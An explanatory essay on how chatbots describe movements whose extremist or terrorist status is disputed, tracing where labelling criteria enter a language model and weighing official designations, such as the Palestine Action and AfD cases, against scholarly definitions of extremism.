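# How language models describe political movements whose extremist status is disputed, and who sets the criteria

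## What is asked of a model, and how it arrives at an answer

People now ask chatbots whether particular political parties, protest campaigns and loose movements are extremist. For many of these groups, the bodies that might settle the question disagree. A government bans a group that some scholars would not call extremist, or a watchdog lists a party that the courts leave alone. Such a group is a *disputed movement*, and the classifying word at stake, such as extremist, terrorist, far-right or hate group, is a *label*. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that composes text from patterns in a very large body of writing. The company that trains the model and offers it to the public is its *developer*. Enough people use chatbots for the wording of the answers to matter. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites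 an estimate that around 13% of eligible British voters may have used conversational AI to inform their electoral choices.

### Four answers about one group

The Australian government banned the organisation White Australia in May 2026, according to *Neo-Nazi group White Australia banned* (2026), from the Jewish news site J-Wire. The group asked the country's High Court for temporary immunity from the new law and lost, according to J-Wire's *Neo-Nazis lose court bid for stay on hate group listing* (2026). A chatbot asked whether White Australia is extremist could give any of these answers.

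| Kind of answer | Example | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Report of conduct | "It used to go by the name National Socialist Network, and in 2026 it went to the High Court to hold off a new hate law." | Certain events took place |
| Legal status | "Australia lists it as a prohibited hate group, so joining or funding it is a crime there." | A state body took a decision with legal effects, and the decision still stands |
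| Attributed judgement | "J-Wire describes it as neo-Nazi." | A named body made this judgement |
| Label in the model's own voice | "Yes, it is an extremist group." | The group meets some criterion of extremism, which the answer leaves out |

Anyone can check a report of a movement's conduct against the record, though the choice of which acts to report influences the reader's view. A statement of legal status applies to one country at one date, and it can be accurate even if the government's decision was a poor one. An attributed judgement is accurate if the named body made it, but that leaves open why the chatbot quoted that body rather than another. Only a label in the model's own voice asserts that the classification is correct, and a reader cannot test it without knowing the criterion.

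People often conflate these answers, partly because ordinary news writing does. The opening sentence of J-Wire's report on the ban announces the listing and also calls White Australia a neo-Nazi group. The listing is a legal fact, while "neo-Nazi" is the outlet's own description. A hurried reader could conclude that the government had listed the group *as* neo-Nazi, and a model trained on many such sentences could easily make the same mistake.

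Statutes add to the confusion by using everyday words as legal terms. The Australian Government's *Listed prohibited hate groups* explains that, under Australia's Criminal Code, a "prohibited hate group" is only an entity that the government has listed as one. Without the word "prohibited", a statement about a list becomes a judgement about a group. The law behind the list has "Extremism" in its title, but the status it created is "prohibited hate group", according to the summary in the Parliament of Australia's *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism (Criminal and Migration Laws) Bill 2026* (2026). So a chatbot that replies "Yes, Australia has banned it" is reporting the group's legal status, but its "yes" answers the question of whether the group is extremist.

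### The vocabulary of labels

In everyday speech, *extremist* describes a person or group far outside the accepted mainstream, and it is usually an insult. When Martin Luther King was accused of extremism in 1963, he answered that the real question was what kind of extremists people would be. Scholars and governments use narrower, competing definitions, and the word's legal weight varies between countries. According to Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) in *Beyond the pale*, the United States does not outlaw extremist speech as such. Britain does not directly outlaw extremist views either, but its government undertakes not to fund or legitimise groups that promote them, so it needs an official definition. Germany's interior ministry uses the word only for efforts against the democratic constitutional order. Russia bans extremist material, and its authorities have applied the term to Jehovah's Witnesses.

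*Terrorist* adds violence, or readiness for it, to the meaning of *extremist*. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025) uses working definitions in which an extremist voices opposition to fundamental values including democracy, while a terrorist is a criminal with an ideological motive who is willing to kill or harm civilians. Three raters from the research team used these definitions, along with a "centrist" category, to sort 839 anonymised quotations, and classed 130 as extremist and 28 as terrorist. Many states also keep terrorist lists, and the formal decision to add a group to one is called a *designation*. The British form, *proscription*, makes it a crime to belong to the group or support it. The legal category can be much broader than the everyday picture of a terrorist. Al-Monitor's *Fight over pro-Palestinian group ban heads to UK's highest court* (2026) points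 out that Britain's ban on the protest group Palestine Action puts it in the same legal category as al-Qaeda and Hezbollah.

*Radical* describes a wish for fundamental change. Scholars who distinguish radicalism from extremism tend to agree that a radical may accept pluralism and universal rights. The word rarely has legal force.

*Far-right* describes where a group's ideas fall on the political spectrum. It covers parties that compete in elections and accept the results as well as groups that reject democracy altogether, so the term alone doesn't show whether a group is violent or illegal.

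*Hate group* usually means an organisation hostile to people because of their race, religion or a similar characteristic. In the United States, private watchdogs apply the term, and it has no legal effect. In Australia, it has been part of a criminal statute since January 2026. It is an offence there to direct, join, recruit for, train with, fund or support a listed group, and a group stays listed indefinitely unless the responsible minister removes it.

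"Extremist" can be a criminal classification in Russia and an insult in the United States. When a chatbot uses such a term without naming a country, readers can't tell whether it is reporting a legal status or making a judgement.

### What the training text contributes

A language model's description of a group starts with the text the model was trained on. The developer collects this text and adjusts the model until it is good at predicting how a passage continues. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, puts the amount at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), licensed datasets, material from the company's own web crawler, conversations that users have allowed it to use, and text generated by other models. A collection that large probably includes government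 ban lists, press reports and encyclopedia entries, as well as what a group and its enemies have written about it.

A model can learn to associate a group with the label "extremist" without anyone choosing a definition of extremism. It learns which words tend to accompany the group's name, and the information about who first applied the label is easily lost. Nikolaev and Mattheis observe that assembling a training corpus separates texts from their original context. They also found extremists' own writing in Dolma, an open training corpus. They had language models screen a random sample of 200,000 documents, and Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of the flagged texts. Ten contained extremist narratives, nine of them right-wing, and six more were hate speech. From this they estimate that about one document in 2,000 is extremist or hateful, which would mean hundreds of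 thousands across the corpus. Because Mattheis read so few texts, the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact rate.

The political balance of the training text also seems to matter. Ceron and colleagues classified samples from the training data of three families of open models and found that left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones. They then gave the models 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, in 72 wordings each, and compared the models' stances on eight policy issues with the stances in the training data. The correlation was 0.88, which is strong but does not establish cause. The statements concerned policies such as migration and welfare. It is plausible that the labels a model gives to parties also follow the balance of its training text, but the study did not test this.

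Governments contribute too, through the media they own or control. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured the share of state media in large collections of web text. In English, it was about 0.2% of pages in 2025. It was 7.8% in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur, where more than half of it came from outlets under government control. If one of these governments calls a movement terrorist or extremist, that label may therefore influence answers in the local language far more than answers in English.

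A developer can also deliberately introduce a criterion at this stage by filtering the corpus. To remove extremist texts, the developer has to decide what counts as extremist, and Nikolaev and Mattheis got different sets of texts from different definitions.

### What the developer adds

After this first stage, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. The developer then trains it on example dialogues and on comparisons, in which people or other models pick the better of two answers and the training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the technical report that accompanies a model's release), Anthropic writes that it pays workers on outside platforms for tasks that include making such choices, and that it trains the model towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. The developer may write down a criterion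 for labelling movements at this stage, or the people choosing between answers may teach the model an unwritten one by favouring a blunt "yes" or a careful "the government lists it as".

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules for its models as the Model Spec. Objectivity is one of the defaults, and only an explicit instruction from a user, or from a business building on the model, can override it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully follow the rules, because training can lag behind changes to the text, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can never cover every case. A published rule on labels is therefore better evidence of what a developer wants than of what its chatbot will write about a particular group.

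The developer's standing instructions come next, in a *system prompt* that the company places before each conversation and that the user normally does not see. The September text in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), written for what was then the company's most capable public model, directs Claude to be cautious about giving personal opinions on contested political topics and to offer a fair overview of the positions. If a user demands a yes-or-no answer about a contested issue or figure, Claude may decline to give one and explain why. These rules discourage Claude from simply labeling a movement in its own voice. They do not define "extremist" or point to any list, so whether Claude relies on a ban, a scholar's definition or a watchdog's entry depends on its earlier training.

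The published prompt also does not show all the instructions Claude can receive. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes the version used in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions used in chats with search. The programmer Simon Willison asked Fable 5.1 about this. Its reply, reproduced in his *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), was that further blocks follow the core prompt, including guidelines on web search and citation. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence by itself, but this one is consistent with what the company acknowledges. Businesses that build products on Claude do not receive this prompt and can write their own instructions, with whatever criterion for labels they choose.

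### Retrieved pages and the date of an answer

Many chatbots can search the web and base their answers on the pages they find. The answer then takes its criterion for extremism from whoever published the page, such as a government ministry or a watchdog. Li and colleagues tested a version of this with territorial disputes. When they gave models a country's state media to draw on, the answers moved towards that country's claims, and the effect was strongest with English-language outlets aimed at foreigners. A terrorist label is a different sort of claim from a border, but there is no obvious reason why a government's label for its opponents could not enter answers in the same way.

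Without search, a model's answer can be no more recent than its training text, which ends at a date called the *training cut-off*. This date varies even within one company. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives dates from August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 to January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. The Australian government listed the Islamist organisation Hizb ut-Tahrir as a prohibited hate group on 6 March 2026. The training text of a model with a January 2026 cut-off cannot include that listing, but the training text of Fable 5.1, whose cut-off is June 2026, could. Two models from one developer could therefore give opposite answers to the same question about legal status, each consistent with its training text. None of these models' training text could cover what happened when the Palestine Action case reached Britain's Supreme Court in November 2026.

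If a court lifts a ban shortly before a model's training cut-off, the model may still describe the ban as in force, because its training data contains only a few weeks of reports on the ruling and years of text written while the ban stood.

Developers can partly compensate for a model's outdated knowledge. The Fable 5.1 prompt directs Claude to give its latest information with a warning that it may be out of date, to suggest a web search, and not to confirm or deny later events it cannot check. Developers can also add news to the prompt. Willison quotes a passage from the Claude Opus 5 prompt about export controls imposed after the model's cut-off, and a developer could add a new designation in the same way. Search helps most, provided the page is current. One copy of the Australian government's list still shows Hizb ut-Tahrir as the only entry, although the minister announced the listing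 of White Australia in May. A chatbot that retrieved that copy would report, citing the government, that White Australia is not on the list.

### Four views of what a model should go by

Since a criterion can enter at every one of these stages, whether or not anyone intends it, the dispute is over which one should govern the answer. There are four main views:

- A model should follow official designations, meaning the decisions of governments and courts.
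- A model should apply a scholarly definition to the group's record.
- A model should rely on the lists of monitoring organisations (private bodies that track groups they consider hateful or extremist) and of platforms, the companies that host users' posts and remove some of them.
- A model should report conduct and attribute every label, stating who applies it, when and by what criterion.

They part on these points:

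- Who decides in practice: the developer, a government, or whoever complains.
- Whether models apply any criterion consistently across groups.
- Whether a label is a statement of fact, for which a group could sue.
- How much evidence a label needs before a model uses it.

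## The view that models should follow official designations

On this view, a model asked whether a group is terrorist or extremist should find out what the relevant government or court has decided. In a modest version, the model only reports the decision, for example by saying "This group has been banned in Britain since July 2025." In a more ambitious version, the model treats the decision as settling the matter, so it calls a banned group terrorist in its own voice and avoids the word if no state has acted. The arguments for deferring to the state mostly support the modest version.

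### Why defer to the state

Anyone can look up a designation and see when it took effect. The official who made it had to apply a test that a legislature wrote, and the group can challenge the result in court. A developer could publish its own definition of terrorism, but it is unelected, and a group could not challenge its decisions in court.

The state also has evidence that no developer can get. According to *Ammori v SSHD* (2026), the Court of Appeal's judgment on Britain's ban of the protest group Palestine Action, a review group of officials and police had five documents to work from when it considered the ban. They included an assessment by the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which analyses terrorist threats for the government, and a police report on what a ban would achieve. Part of the evidence is secret, and the judges wrote a separate closed judgment about it. A developer has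 press reports, the group's own publications and whatever else is on the web.

The judges gave weight to the minister's assessment partly because she had experts to advise her and answered to the public for the result. If judges should hesitate to overrule her, a software company presumably should too. But the court was considering who may ban a group, and historians and reporters routinely describe groups without deferring to ministers.

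Users often need to know the legal position, whatever they think of it. In Britain, inviting support for a proscribed group carries up to 14 years in prison, and displaying something that suggests support carries up to six months. The Court of Appeal accepted that the ban on Palestine Action may silence people who only want to speak up for Palestinians, some of them because of a "genuine misunderstanding about what is lawful and what is not". A chatbot needs the official list to tell these people correctly that marching for the Palestinian cause is legal but inviting support for Palestine Action is a crime.

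### Three legal tests

In Britain the decision lies with the Home Secretary, the minister for policing and security. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, the minister must first believe that an organisation is "concerned in terrorism", which means that it commits, prepares for, promotes or encourages terrorism, or is otherwise concerned in it. The Act's definition of terrorism has three elements:

- Someone takes or threatens action of a certain kind, such as serious violence against a person or serious damage to property.
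- The aim is to influence the government or to intimidate the public.
- The purpose is to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

If a group meets this test, the minister may ban it but does not have to. A published policy lists five factors to weigh: the nature and scale of the group's activities, the threat to the United Kingdom, the threat to British nationals abroad, the group's presence in the country, and the need to support other states against terrorism. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve an order, though in urgent cases they can approve it afterwards. The group has no right to a hearing beforehand. Once banned, it can apply to the minister for removal and, if that fails, appeal to a special tribunal.

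The Immigration and Nationality Act lets the US Secretary of State designate a group as a foreign terrorist organisation if the Secretary finds that it is foreign, that it engages in terrorism or keeps the capability and intent to do so, and that this threatens American citizens or national security. The Secretary consults the Attorney General and the Treasury, tells congressional leaders a week in advance, and publishes the designation in the Federal Register. Once the designation is published, material support for the group is a federal crime, banks must freeze its funds, and its foreign members cannot enter the country. The group has 30 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington for a review, which relies on a file compiled by the government that may contain secret material. In 1999 that court held that it could not review the finding on national security because it is a political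 judgement. A group can petition for removal after two years, and the Secretary must review each designation at least every five years.

Germany's domestic intelligence service, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz (BfV), classifies groups without banning them. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party. The BfV looks for efforts against the "free democratic basic order", which it defines by human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, and it classifies groups in stages. In a *test case*, there are some indications of such efforts, but too few to justify informants and other intelligence methods. In a *suspected case*, there are enough to permit those methods. In a *confirmed extremist effort*, the indications amount to certainty. A party counts as extremist only if extremist aims shape its overall character, so a few extremist members are not enough. Parties can challenge a classification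 in the administrative courts. Each of the 16 federal states also has its own authority, and the categories vary between them.

The British and American tests cover violence or serious damage, including preparing for it or encouraging it. The German test is based on political aims, so a party can be officially extremist even if none of its members has committed violence or damaged property. A model that follows official designations therefore applies a different criterion of extremism for each country.

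### Palestine Action

Palestine Action began in 2020. Its main target was Elbit Systems UK, which belongs to an Israeli arms manufacturer, but it also attacked banks and other companies that it believed were helping Elbit. Its *Underground Manual* of 2023 advised supporters to form small secret cells and explained how to damage a site without getting caught.

In March 2025 the government's review group concluded that Palestine Action was concerned in terrorism. The reviewers based their finding that it had committed terrorist acts on three incidents of serious property damage, at a Thales factory in Glasgow in 2022 and at Instro Precision in Kent and Elbit's premises in Bristol in 2024. Officials told the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, that they knew of no earlier ban based on damage to property. She accepted the recommendation in May but then asked for more information. On 20 June activists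 broke into the air force base at Brize Norton and sprayed paint into the engines of two military aircraft, and she confirmed the ban the same day. It took effect on 5 July 2025.

Huda Ammori, one of the group's two founders, challenged the ban in court. In February 2026 a Divisional Court of three High Court judges held it unlawful on two grounds, which they summarised in *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). The first concerned the minister's own policy. She had counted the new powers police would gain against the group and its supporters as a reason for the ban. The judges read the policy as a limit on her discretion, so any extra factor had to explain why this particular group needed banning. Because every ban gives the police new powers, those powers were not a reason to ban this group in particular.

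The second ground was that the ban was disproportionate. It restricted the speech and assembly of peaceful supporters to a "very significant" degree, and only a very small number of the group's actions amounted to terrorism. Prosecutors could deal with those and the group's other crimes under ordinary criminal law. The judges thought the terrorist activity had not yet reached the level, scale and persistence that would justify a ban.

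The judges did not clear Palestine Action of terrorism. Ammori had never challenged the minister's assessment that the group was concerned in terrorism, and the Divisional Court gave real weight to the fact that it had committed terrorist acts as the law defines them. The court also rejected the claim that the group practised civil disobedience. The ban stayed in force while the parties argued about an appeal, so membership remained a crime. A chatbot relying only on that week's headlines could have told a user that Palestine Action was now legal, and the user could have gone to prison for acting on that answer.

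On 15 June 2026 five judges of the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. They held that the policy's five factors were only examples, so the minister could consider the benefits to the police and everything the group did, including recruitment, fundraising and actions that were not terrorism. The judges then reassessed proportionality themselves. They held that the lower court had looked too narrowly at past terrorist acts, when the main question was future risk. The minister's file recorded 158 "direct action events" since August 2024, 28 of them with significant damage, and the experts thought the campaign was escalating. Prosecuting individuals after the event would not break up a network of secret cells.

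The judges recognised that the ban would deter some lawful protest, and they rejected the government's argument that support for the group fell outside the right to free expression altogether. They still found the ban justified, partly because they allowed the minister a wide margin of judgement on national security. Her decision "may have been borderline", they wrote, but this did not reduce that margin. *Court of Appeal overturns Palestine Action proscription ruling*, a legal commentary in Solicitors Journal, treats this deference as the more significant correction to the lower court. The legal commentator David Allen Green was critical, arguing in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law* that an already broad law now comes with broad ministerial powers.

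Ammori had permission for a further appeal by the end of July, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action founder allowed to appeal proscription in Supreme Court* (2026). The Supreme Court heard the case on 4 and 5 November 2026 and reserved its judgment. The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) summarises the arguments. Ammori's barrister said the authorities had classed only three of the group's 385 actions over five years as terrorism. The government replied that serious property damage can be terrorism even without violence or intent to endanger life. Two Jewish organisations supported the ban because activists had attacked Jewish charities and businesses. A group of Jewish supporters of the Palestinian cause called it a "fundamental fallacy" that Palestine Action had targeted Jews.

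A government's access to secret evidence does not make its forecasts reliable. Officials had advised the minister that the severe penalties would "deter rather than embolden individuals". By October 2025 police had arrested more than 2,000 people in the protests against the ban, according to Ammori's lawyers. By June 2026 more than 700 cases were pending in the criminal courts of England and Wales, and by November arrests since the ban had passed 3,000. Police arrested another 27 people outside the Supreme Court on the first day of the hearing. The penalties may have deterred many people who never appear in arrest figures, but Euronews' *UK Supreme Court to hear appeal against ban on Palestine Action group* (2026) describes the ban as having failed to quell support.

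This history gives some support to the modest version of the view, because from 5 July 2025 until the Supreme Court hearing it was always possible to state the group's legal status accurately, even in the months when a court had held the ban unlawful. It gives less support to the ambitious version. The courts were deciding whether a minister could lawfully ban the group, and they started from a definition of terrorism that includes smashing equipment for a political cause. Many people who ask a chatbot whether Palestine Action is terrorist are really asking whether that definition is sensible.

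The file also shows that the government wanted the label to influence opinion. The review group expected a ban to discredit the group's "brand" and recommended a "robust comms strategy" to go with it. According to the advice to the minister, proscription would signal more strongly than financial sanctions that the group was terrorist and not a legitimate protest organisation. Even if the label is accurate, a model that repeats it in its own voice passes on a message that the government designed to persuade, and the user may take it for a neutral description.

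### The AfD

The Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) has seats in the German parliament, the European Parliament and 15 of the 16 state parliaments. In January 2019 the BfV announced that it was treating the party as a test case, and a month later the administrative court in Cologne forbade the BfV to say so publicly. The BfV moved the party up to a suspected case in 2021. The AfD challenged that decision at three levels of courts and lost.

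On 2 May 2025, four days before a new government took office, the BfV announced that the AfD was a confirmed right-wing extremist effort. Its main reason was the party's ethnic idea of the German people. The BfV said that the AfD does not regard German citizens with family roots in mainly Muslim countries as equal members of that people, and that its leading politicians keep stirring up hostility to migrants and Muslims. The AfD sued three days later. VG Köln's *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (2026), the text of the Cologne court's decision, sets out the party's arguments. The AfD said that it could lawfully speak of a German people in a cultural sense, that "remigration" meant only the lawful return of foreigners who had to leave, and that the remarks of individual members did not shape the party as a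 whole. It also complained that the BfV left other parties alone when they said similar things, and that the outgoing interior minister had ordered the upgrade for political reasons.

On 26 February 2026 the Cologne Administrative Court largely granted the AfD's request for an interim order. Until the court decides the main case, the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence agency, may not classify or treat the party as confirmed extremist or announce that it does so. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €10,000. The BfV also had to delete its announcement from its website.

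The court was sufficiently certain that there were efforts within the AfD against the democratic order, according to Junge Welt's *AfD gewinnt in Eilverfahren um Einstufung als »rechtsextrem«* (2026). But it found no clear evidence that these efforts represented the party's overall direction, according to *German Court Blocks Intelligence Agency From Branding AfD 'Confirmed Extremist'* (2026) in the conservative outlet The European Conservative. The ruling therefore supports neither an unqualified statement that the AfD is extremist nor one that a court has cleared it. The BfV could appeal to the higher court in Münster. The ruling did not affect the party's earlier status as a suspected case, which the courts had already upheld.

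The AfD lost a related case in Lower Saxony, where the state authority had raised the party's branch to an "object of observation of considerable significance", the state's own category. On 1 June 2026 the administrative court in Hanover refused to suspend the new classification. The ruling allows more intrusive surveillance in principle, according to a press release from the state interior ministry (Niedersächsisches Innenministerium), *Verwaltungsgericht Hannover lehnt Eilantrag der AfD Niedersachsen gegen Hochstufung durch Verfassungsschutz ab* (2026). The evidence included party figures' use of terms such as "passport Germans" for naturalised citizens, which the judges saw as dividing Germans into first and second class.

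The higher court in Lüneburg rejected the branch's appeal on 29 October. MiGAZIN's *AfD Niedersachsen* (2026) reports that the judges found sufficient evidence of a racist idea of the people, systematic contempt for Muslims and attacks on democratic institutions. This too was an interim ruling, and Tageblatt's *AfD scheitert mit Beschwerde gegen vorläufige Hochstufung* (2026) says the upgrade is still undecided.

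In Munich, Bavaria's highest administrative court (BayVGH) ruled in a final decision on 16 June 2026 that the state may keep the AfD under observation. Its press release, *AfD darf vom bayerischen Verfassungsschutz beobachtet werden* (2026), reports that the court backed a lower court's finding that statements about remigration, fantasies of overthrowing the system and the defamation of migrants and Muslims went beyond legitimate criticism. The court saw no sign that the state had influenced what senior party members said, a suspicion the AfD had also raised in Cologne.

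These rulings are compatible with the one from Cologne. The Bavarian court considered whether observation is lawful, which requires less evidence than a confirmed classification. The courts in Hanover and Lüneburg considered only one state branch. When Lower Saxony announced its upgrade in February 2026, four other states already rated their own AfD branches as confirmed extremist, according to Junge Welt. So the correct answer to "Is the AfD officially extremist?" depends on which authority and which part of the party the user means.

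The AfD's status has consequences even though the party is legal. In August 2026 a court in Saxony-Anhalt confirmed that the authorities may withdraw gun licences from AfD members and supporters because of their ties to the party, according to n-tv's *Urteil* (2026). A sports shooter there who asks a chatbot about the AfD's status may have a practical reason to want the local answer.

A model that treats official decisions as authoritative should also have stopped calling the AfD "confirmed extremist" on 26 February. The order binds only the federal authorities, so newspapers, scholars and developers can still use the term. But from that date, a developer that used it could no longer say it was merely following the BfV.

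### Lists that conflict or serve power

Britain and Germany have independent courts that sometimes rule against the government, and both cases went through them. Many designations get much less scrutiny.

On 22 September 2025 President Trump signed an executive order designating antifa, a loose movement of militant anti-fascists, as a "domestic terrorist organization". US law defines domestic terrorism, but Congress has never created a list of domestic terrorist groups or a procedure for adding to one. The US list of foreign terrorist groups does not cover a movement inside the country. The order therefore rests on no statutory test, and it does not make support for antifa a crime as a foreign listing would. Antifa also has no central organisation that could appeal. Two months later the State Department added to the foreign list four groups in Germany, Italy and Greece that it described as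 antifa. "The United States has designated antifa" could refer to either decision, but only the second has the full legal effects that most people would assume.

A model that adopted every official label in its own voice would have to call gay and transgender activists extremists, because Russia's Supreme Court ruled on 30 November 2023 that the "international LGBT movement" was extremist. The justice ministry had asked for the ruling, the court heard the case behind closed doors, and no organisation of that name existed to defend itself. Taking part in the movement now carries a prison sentence in Russia, and in March 2024 the country's financial monitoring agency added it to its list of terrorists and extremists. The ruling nonetheless has many of the features that make designations attractive, since it is public and dated, and the country's highest court made it under a statute.

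A defender of the view could reasonably limit it to countries with fair trials and independent courts. The developer would then have to decide which countries qualify, and could not rely on an official list to do so. Some cases would be easy, but others would be difficult because even well-functioning democracies have listed groups for reasons that now seem unjustified.

The African National Congress (ANC) fought apartheid in South Africa, and its armed wing planted bombs. A 1988 Pentagon report counted it among the world's terrorist groups. The ANC was never on the American list of foreign terrorist organisations, begun in 1997, but immigration law treated its members as terrorists and required them to get special waivers to enter the United States until Congress changed the law in July 2008. By then Nelson Mandela had won the Nobel Peace Prize, served a full term as South Africa's president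 and been retired for nine years. Officials in Washington no longer saw the ANC as a terrorist threat, but changing the rule had not been urgent for anyone with the power to do it.

Terrorist lists can change quickly when a government has a reason to act, as they did for the Syrian Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS). HTS grew out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, and the United States and Britain both treated it as a terrorist group. In December 2024 it led the overthrow of Bashar al-Assad, and its leader became Syria's president. The United States removed HTS from its list of foreign terrorist organizations on 8 July 2025, citing the group's announced dissolution and the new government's promise to fight terrorism. Britain, a close ally, kept its ban for over three more months, until October, and said it lifted the ban partly to work more closely with the new government.

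Both governments may well have been right to change course. American law lets the Secretary of State revoke a designation if circumstances have changed or if national security warrants it, and the second ground does not require any change in the group. Removing HTS from the list in July 2025 did not make its earlier actions less violent. Governments use designations to decide how to deal with a group from now on, so a designation can be useful without accurately describing the group's history.

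Allies can also disagree because their laws differ. In the Palestine Action case, a UN human rights expert argued that other European states do not treat serious property damage as terrorism. The Court of Appeal saw no proof of a European consensus against such bans, but it accepted that states have different rules about terrorism. The same damage could therefore make a group terrorist under one country's law but not another's.

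### Status by country and date

A natural reply to these cases is that a model should report each designation with its country and date. "Russia's Supreme Court declared it extremist in 2023" is true and doesn't commit the model to agreeing with the court. Disagreement between lists is then no longer a problem, because the model can report both.

| Question and date | Accurate status answer | What the user may still want to know |
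|---|---|---|
| Is Palestine Action terrorist? (March 2026) | "Britain bans it as a terrorist organisation. The High Court has held the ban unlawful, but it remains in force, so supporting the group is still a crime." | Is wrecking equipment terrorism? |
| Is the AfD extremist? (March 2026) | "Germany's domestic intelligence service may not call the whole party confirmed extremist for now. Several state authorities use that term for their local branches." | How much influence do the extremists have in the party? |
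| Is HTS terrorist? (August 2025) | "Britain bans it. The United States removed it from its list in July." | Has it really given up violence? |
| Is antifa terrorist? (October 2025) | "A presidential order calls it a domestic terrorist organisation, but US law has no list of such organisations." | How much violence have its supporters committed? |

These answers are useful, and developers seem to have little reason to object to them. But they require current information and a choice of country. If a user in Brazil asks in English about a Kurdish or Palestinian group, the model has to mention one government's list first, and a user who reads only the first sentence will see only that government's view. Listing every state's position would be fairer but would often make the answer hard to find.

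Answers that report a group's official status are weakest when no state has listed the group. In court, Ammori compared Palestine Action with the climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, and with an animal rights campaign that had caused about £1 million of damage without being banned. The Court of Appeal replied that the government had never assessed any of those groups as concerned in terrorism, so they were not comparable. This reasoning settles a legal claim about discrimination, but a user cannot learn from it whether the animal rights campaign would have met the test if officials had applied it.

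In Britain the Home Secretary chooses which groups officials consider, and may decline to ban one that meets the test. A group's absence from the list can mean that officials examined it and found nothing, that they found a lot but thought a ban unwise, or that nobody looked. The government rarely explains which. Under the ambitious version of the view, a model should withhold the label in all three cases. Under the modest version, it can report only that the group is not on the list, so a user who wants to know whether the group is extremist needs another criterion.

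## The view that models should apply a scholarly definition

Most groups that people might ask about are not on any government's list, so a user cannot learn from their legal status whether they are extremist. A model could instead compare a group's record with a scholarly definition and report the result. It might answer, "By J.M. Berger's definition, this group is extremist because its programme calls for expelling a religious minority, whatever that minority does."

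Readers can check an answer that applies a published definition and cites its evidence, and anyone who disagrees can point to the part that does not fit. The developer can also apply the same definition to every group. The Court of Appeal would not compare Palestine Action with an animal rights campaign that officials had never assessed, but a model with a definition could assess both.

A group's classification under a scholarly definition also wouldn't depend on who governs. The United States took HTS off its terrorist list after the group came to power in Syria, whereas a scholar would ask whether the group's beliefs had changed.

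J.M. Berger makes this argument at length in *The Social Construction of Extremism* (2024). Berger, a former journalist who now studies extremist movements, sorts dozens of published definitions into five types, based on distance from social norms, unacceptable tactics, opposition to the state, traits such as rigidity, or conflict between groups. He argues that the first three types let the powerful decide who is extremist. Russia's 2002 law, for example, includes "debasement of national dignity" in its definition, which could cover much ordinary dissent. Berger admits that no definition will stop politicians from misusing the word, but he thinks a good one makes the misuse easier to refute.

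A developer who accepts all this still has to pick a definition, and the leading ones differ in what they require.

### What four definitions require

Berger (2018), in *Extremism*, defines extremism as the belief that an in-group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against an out-group. The in-group is the "us" of a shared identity, such as a race, religion or nation, and the out-group is whoever that identity excludes. Hostile action ranges from verbal attacks through discrimination to genocide. The need for it must be unconditional, so the definition covers a genocidal war but not an ordinary one, such as a border war that ends once the border is settled. It also covers demands to arrest or deport all followers of a religion, but not disapproval of the religion's tenets.

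Governments and nonviolent groups can both meet this definition. Berger's examples include the laws that enforced racial segregation in the United States. In early 2026, he wrote in *Anatomy of Extremism* that Minnesota was under siege by "anti-immigrant extremists" working for the federal government, and he named two immigration agencies. A government is unlikely to put its own agencies on an extremist list, so only an independent definition could cover this case. But the essay is a call to resist, and it does not test the agencies against each part of the definition. Their defenders could cite Berger's exception for laws that regulate behaviour, and a model would have to decide who was right.

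Alex Schmid, who ran the United Nations' Terrorism Prevention Branch from 1999 to 2005, prefers a list of traits. According to Schmid (2013), in *Radicalisation, De-Radicalisation, Counter-Radicalisation*, extremist groups in democracies tend to have a programme with many of these elements:

- opposition to the constitution, to democracy and to pluralism (the acceptance of competing beliefs and interests)
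- fanaticism, intolerance and black-or-white thinking
- rejection of the rule of law, on the principle that the end justifies the means
- willingness to use any means, including massive political violence if the opportunity arises

Schmid contrasts extremists with radicals, who are open-minded and may be democrats. Because "many" sets no exact threshold, two careful readers could agree on every fact about a group and still disagree about the label. Berger also doubts that rigidity is a good test. He points out that almost every society is inflexible about murder and cannibalism, while al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch changed so much that it broke away and became Islamic State. His objection applies to only part of Schmid's list, which also includes hostility to democracy and readiness for violence.

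The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* is an official text, but researchers use it alongside the scholarly ones. Nikolaev and Mattheis, who tested it on language models, date it to 2014. The wording they used is in fact that of 14 March 2024. In 2014 the government still had a definition from 2011, which turned on opposition to British values. The 2024 text covers anyone who promotes an ideology "based on violence, hatred or intolerance" with one of three aims:

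- to destroy other people's fundamental rights and freedoms
- to undermine, overturn or replace Britain's parliamentary democracy and democratic rights
- to create, on purpose, conditions in which others can do either

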